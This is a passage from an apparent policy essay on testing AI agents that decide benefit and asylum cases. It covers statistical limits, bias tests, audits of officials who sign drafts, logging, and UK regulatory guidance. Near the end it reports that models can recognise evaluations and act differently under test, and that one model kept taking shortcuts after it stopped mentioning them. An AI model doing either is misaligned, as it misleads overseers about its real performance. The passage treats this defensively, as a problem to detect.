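All test results and caseloads from here on are invented. Suppose the agent handles 300 files with a decisive statement and gets every one right. Its true failure rate could still be about 1%, because an agent with that rate would get all 300 right about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). By convention, statisticians rule out a failure rate only if it would produce the observed result less than 5% of the time, so this test rules out only rates above about 1%. Dividing three by the number of error-free files gives roughly the same limit, a shortcut called the rule of three.

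An agency that makes 200,000 decisions a year could therefore pass this test and still fail 2,000 people a year. With 3,000 files and no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, or 200 people. A single failure among 300 files raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

These limits hold only if the test files are a fair sample of the real ones. An agency would learn little more from 300 rewordings of one story than from a single file. The agency must also apply the limit to the right group. Every test file here contained a decisive statement, so if only one real claimant in ten makes such a statement, the 1% limit applies to 20,000 cases, which comes to 200 people.

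Repeated attempts weaken the result further. Suppose an agency tries ten different sets of instructions, and the agent fails 1% of the time under each. The chance that the agent gets through 300 files without a failure under at least one set is about 40%. The agency should therefore test its chosen instructions again on files it hasn't used before, and publish the failed attempts along with the successful one.

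The paired files need a different calculation. In 1,000 pairs that differ only in the claimant's sex, the woman alone does worse in 30, the man alone does worse in 12, and the other 958 pairs come out the same. Those 958 contain no information about which sex the agent favours, so they drop out. If sex made no difference, each of the remaining 42 would be like a coin toss, and about 21 would go each way. McNemar's test measures how far the counts are from an even split. It squares the difference between them and divides by their sum:

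(30 − 12)² ÷ (30 + 12) = 324 ÷ 42 ≈ 7.7

Chance alone would produce a value this large about five times in a thousand (p ≈ 0.005), so the agency should conclude that the agent treats women worse. Calculating the coin-toss probability exactly gives about eight in a thousand, which makes no practical difference.

The size of the gap matters more to claimants than the p-value. Women did worse in 18 more pairs per thousand than men did, a gap of 1.8 percentage points, and the true gap plausibly lies between 0.5 and 3.1 points. If women receive half of the 200,000 decisions, that means about 1,800 extra bad outcomes a year, with a plausible range of 500 to 3,100.

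A small test can miss a gap of this size. If 100 pairs included three with a worse result for the woman and one with a worse result for the man, the gap would be two points, but the statistic would be only 1.0, and chance would produce one at least that large about a third of the time. The agency could then truthfully report that it had found no significant bias. A better pass mark would require the top of the plausible range for the gap to fall below a stated limit, such as half a point, so that an agency couldn't pass by testing too few pairs.

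### Why officials must take the same tests

An agency needs officials' results on the same test to know whether an agent would make things better or worse for claimants. An agent that misses 10% of planted contradictions could still be an improvement, because officials might miss 30%.

Engstrom and Ho (2020), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, propose continuing this comparison after a system goes into use, through what they call prospective benchmarking. The agency sets aside a random selection of cases for officials to decide without the tool, then compares the results with those of the AI-assisted cases. Random selection is essential. When the U.S. Social Security Administration assessed a tool that groups similar cases, it compared branches that volunteered to use the tool with branches that refused, so any improvement might have come from keener managers in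 the volunteering branches.

The comparison would also show whether officials who work with the tool have stopped noticing its mistakes, and whether a model has become less accurate because claimants or circumstances have changed. It gives the agency a standard to hold a contractor to, even when the contractor keeps the technical details secret. It also keeps some officials in practice at deciding cases unaided, a skill the agency will need if it ever has to switch the system off.

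Real cases come with no list of correct answers, so the agency learns only how often the agent and the officials disagree. To interpret that rate, it needs to have two officials independently decide some of the same files. If the officials disagree with each other on 15 of 100 files and the agent disagrees with an official on 14, the disagreements do not show that the agent is worse. A panel that does not know who made each decision could then review the disputed files.

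Engstrom and Ho acknowledge that officials may not behave normally in such a comparison. Those who fear for their jobs may work unusually hard to find problems that the system misses, while those who like the system may copy what they expect it to do. Officials who have used a tool for years may look only for the errors it usually flags. They suggest reviewing in teams and including people with long experience from before the tool arrived. They add that extra effort by officials may also help by uncovering errors that the system can learn to catch. They leave open how many cases to set aside and how often to repeat the exercise.

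Officials can also take the planted-file tests if the files arrive among their ordinary work, except for the test of reasons, because they would remember the first version of the file. The impartiality test is also less precise with officials, because the two versions of a file have to go to different people, whose ordinary disagreements make a gap harder to detect. With the agent, 1,000 pairs gave the agency about a four in five chance of detecting a gap of 1.8 points. If officials refuse about 30% of claims, the agency would need roughly 10,000 files in each version to have the same chance of detecting that gap among them.

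The results might look like this:

| Test (all figures invented) | Agent | Officials |
|---|---|---|
| A decisive statement changes the result and appears in the letter | 97% | 91% |
| A bare complaint leaves the result alone | 94% | 98% |
| Altering the fact cited in the letter changes the result | 93% | No way to test |
| Finds a planted contradiction and pursues it | 90% | 71% |
| Decides a complete file without needless questions | 88% | 95% |
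| Extra bad outcomes for women with the same file | 1.8 points | Unknown without about 20,000 files |

### What a lawful pass mark could be

No court seems to have set a numerical pass mark for any of these duties. In Eldridge, the U.S. Supreme Court was sceptical of bare statistics as a measure of fairness. An agency therefore has to choose a standard and be able to defend it.

Human parity, which requires the agent to do at least as well as officials, is the easiest standard to explain. But on the invented figures, the agent is better at hearing and investigating and worse at resisting empty complaints, and parity offers no way to weigh these differences. Parity also depends on how good the officials are. Nearly half of the sampled British asylum decisions failed the department's own quality check, and a court that finds a breach of duty will not excuse it because officials commit the same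 breach. On the other hand, refusing an agent that outperforms overworked officials would leave claimants worse off.

An absolute floor avoids the problem of using poor officials as the benchmark. It suits tasks that ordinary software can guarantee, such as sending notice before payments stop, where anything short of 100% is hard to justify. It also suits tests for sex and race bias, because a woman who loses her benefit for being a woman has a legal complaint even if officials are equally prejudiced. For tasks that rely heavily on judgment, any particular floor is somewhat arbitrary. Setting it at 95% means accepting that up to one claimant in 20 will not get a proper hearing from the agent, so the agency needs a way to find and correct those cases.

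The third option is to balance the stakes, as American courts already do under Eldridge. Suppose the agent fails 2,000 people a year, all of them among the 20,000 who dispute the facts. Having an official spend half an hour on each disputed file would take 10,000 hours, the work of about six people for a year. If the officials caught half of the failures, each failure caught would take ten hours of official time. That is surely worth the time for a disability benefit that someone lives on, but it may not be for a parking permit.

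Balancing the stakes seems the best general approach, with minimum standards for notice and discrimination that apply whatever the stakes, because it helps the agency decide which safeguards to add as well as whether the agent is acceptable. Parity is more useful as a warning, because an agent that does worse than officials on a test should not take over that task. A court would probably leave the agency some latitude in choosing its figures, as English courts do under Tameside, but the agency would have to show that it had chosen them for reasons connected with the decision. Fitting them to a contract it had already signed would not be such a reason.

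### Auditing the officials who sign

If an official signs what the agent drafts, the agency must test the official's review too. Samaha, who defended some rubber-stamping, also considered how to reduce it. According to the abstract in Notice & Comment, he found that the most effective methods, such as "thoughtfulness audits" and having officials explain their decisions live, tend to be the most expensive. Cheaper methods, such as personal sign-offs and waiting periods, have limited effects.

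He also has doubts about the audits, which Pasquale quotes. Rubber-stamping is hard to define and verify, and even random audits cost money. Perhaps most importantly, the people who call for such checks often lack the power to introduce them. A court can decide who must sign, but it has little ability to run an audit programme inside an agency.

An agency can address some of these doubts by planting errors in a small share of drafts, such as a statement that Ms A's records show no change of address when the file plainly contains one. It then counts how many the officials catch and stops any flawed letters they sign from going out. Airport security similarly adds images of weapons to X-ray scans of real bags. The agency can measure this more clearly than whether an official thought about a case. The test should take fairly little work, because software can plant the errors. Some errors should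 be omissions, such as a draft that leaves out her text message, because officials find missing facts harder to spot than false ones.

If officials catch 140 of 200 planted errors and catch real ones at the same rate, 600 of the agent's 2,000 failures would still reach claimants. The real number would probably be higher, since real errors may be subtler than planted ones. Samaha's point about power still applies, because an agency that doesn't want to know the figure doesn't have to collect it.

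The British regulator has approached the question from data protection law. The Information Commissioner's Office, known as the ICO, published draft guidance in March 2026 on what counts as meaningful human involvement in an automated decision. Under ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making, the official should:

- assess the decision at a point where the assessment can really affect the outcome;
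- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks;
- take account of the data and factors behind the decision.

The official should meet these criteria for every decision before it takes effect, and the organisation should keep a record of what the official did. Spot checks aren't enough, because the decisions that nobody checks have no human involvement. An agency that audits one signed letter in 50 may learn whether its reviews work, but the other 49 still aren't human decisions if the officials only clicked "approve".

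The guidance is still a draft. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on 29 May, and in September a new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's work (DCMS, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*, 2026). In November, the contents page of the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising, still listed the guidance as forthcoming.

Without testing, the criteria rely heavily on what organisations report about themselves. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites research in which 84% of organisations that had adopted AI said they checked its output and 67% reported significant checking. Those figures don't measure how many mistakes the checks caught.

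Agreement rates are better evidence, although they are ambiguous. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) reports that the ICO wanted organisations to flag reviewers who routinely agree with a system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output. The ICO's draft *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) warns that if reviewers regularly change decisions that people have challenged, the system itself may have a fault. An official who approves 998 drafts out of 1,000 may be inattentive, or the agent may have been right 998 times. An agency can investigate by planting 20 errors among those drafts and counting how many the official catches.

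### Logs that a court can use

These tests measure how the system behaves across many files, but a court hearing Ms A's claim needs to know what happened in hers. Ordinary software should record the case as it happens, because an agent's later account of its own work is weak evidence. The record should include:

- the exact version of the model, its settings and the agency's instructions;
- every document as it stood when the agent read it, since the address table may have changed since;
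- each request the agent made, including those that failed, and what came back;
- all messages to and from Ms A;
- the agent's written reasoning, where the supplier makes it available;
- the draft, the official's changes, and how long the official had the file open.

Her expert could use these to rerun the case with the address corrected and see whether the result changes. That is possible only while the model is still available. Suppliers retire old models, so the agency's contract should guarantee access to each version until the time for appeals has passed. An agency that runs a downloadable model can keep a copy. The logs will contain medical details, so access to them should be strictly limited, but Ms A should still be able to see her own.

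The ICO draft covers part of this list. Under the draft, an organisation should use a system that can produce an audit trail of the key decision points and the factors considered at each. If the system considered alternatives, the organisation should understand why the system did not prefer them. The Information Commission has since asked for evidence specifically about AI agents, and logging is one of the six themes (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). The answers will feed into a statutory code on AI and automated decisions.

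An agency also needs someone who can explain the log. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Contestability*, part of the Australian government's AI impact assessment tool, advises agencies to have a staff member who can answer questions in a court or tribunal about what an AI system did. It also advises them to tell people when AI "materially influenced" an action that significantly affects them, and how to challenge it. The term covers a system that only recommended a decision or supplied substantive analysis for one. Someone in Ms A's position in Australia should therefore be told about the agent even if an official made the decision, though asylum applicants in Britain get no such notice.

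The test results belong in the court file too. Engstrom and Ho point out that an American claimant who appeals a refusal of disability benefit can normally win only the benefit, while the system that made the mistake stays the same. They would let claimants ask for the system to be repaired as well. To do that, a claimant needs to see more than her own log, because a gap in outcomes between women and men appears only across thousands of cases. Ascher and Lewis argue that an American agency relying on a language model to make rules must explain how it chose and prompted the model, how it checked the output, and why it trusts the results. An agency that had run the four tests could answer most of those questions from its records.

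How testing would become compulsory is less clear, but Engstrom and Ho list several routes. Congress could require benchmarking, or tell judges to defer more to decisions made with systems that had passed it. Courts could treat decisions made with untested systems as arbitrary, although claimants would first have to get such a case before a court. The President could order agencies to benchmark their systems. Agencies could also do this voluntarily, but Engstrom and Ho are not hopeful, because agencies have more reason to advertise successes than to look for failures.

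### When the model changes

A test result applies to one model with one set of instructions and tools. The agency should rerun the tests whenever any of these or the law changes. It should also rerun them at fixed intervals because claimants change too. For example, an agent that did well on earlier letters may do worse once most claimants use chatbots to write their letters.

McNemar's method can also test an update to the agent. Say the agency runs 2,000 files through the old and new versions, and the new one corrects 40 old mistakes but makes 15 new ones. The statistic is 25² ÷ 55, or about 11.4, so the new version is very probably better overall. The agency should still read the 15 files with new mistakes. If most of them involve people who reported a move to the housing office, the update has improved the average but made results worse for that group.

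Some of the test files should stay secret. If a supplier sees them, it may train the next model on them, deliberately or not, and the agent will then do well on the test without having improved on anything else.

A harder problem is that models can recognise a test. Developers have found that recent models sometimes write in their reasoning that a task looks like an evaluation, and that this can affect what they do. An agent might check every record in a tidy invented file and skip half of them in a real one. The rule of three would then limit only its failure rate in tests, not in real use.

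The agency can make its tests harder to recognise by building them from closed cases, with the coffee stains and contradictory dates left in, and sending them through the same system on an ordinary working day. To check whether the tests are still recognisable, it can ask another model to sort test files from real ones. If that model succeeds nearly every time, the agent probably could too. The agency can also compare how the agent handles the two kinds of file. If it opens an average of nine records in the tests and five in comparable live cases, it is behaving differently, whatever the reason. Training the agent not to mention tests would be a mistake, because it might still recognise them without saying so, just as Google's model kept taking shortcuts after it stopped mentioning them.

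The randomly chosen real cases in Engstrom and Ho's proposal are the best protection against an agent detecting that it is being tested, because they contain no planted facts. But they can't show whether the agent would catch a contradiction that nobody else has noticed, so an agency also needs test cases with planted facts.

### What no score can supply

All these tests measure task requirements. A score of 100% would be good evidence that an agent responds to what people tell it, treats them alike, gives its real reasons and follows up gaps in a file, but it would not give the agent the legal power to decide.

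The tests also have no bearing on duties that belong to one person, such as the minister's duty in the Hindmarsh Island case, because an agent that assessed the documents perfectly would still not be the minister. The same goes for a claimant's interest in having a fellow human listen to her, if the law protects that interest for its own sake, although a test can measure whether her account changed the result.

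Planting errors in briefs comes closest to testing what goes on in an official's mind, but it gives only indirect evidence about any particular case. A minister who caught every planted error in a hundred briefs would have shown that he reads carefully. A court deciding whether he formed his own view of one family's application would still need evidence of how he handled that application.
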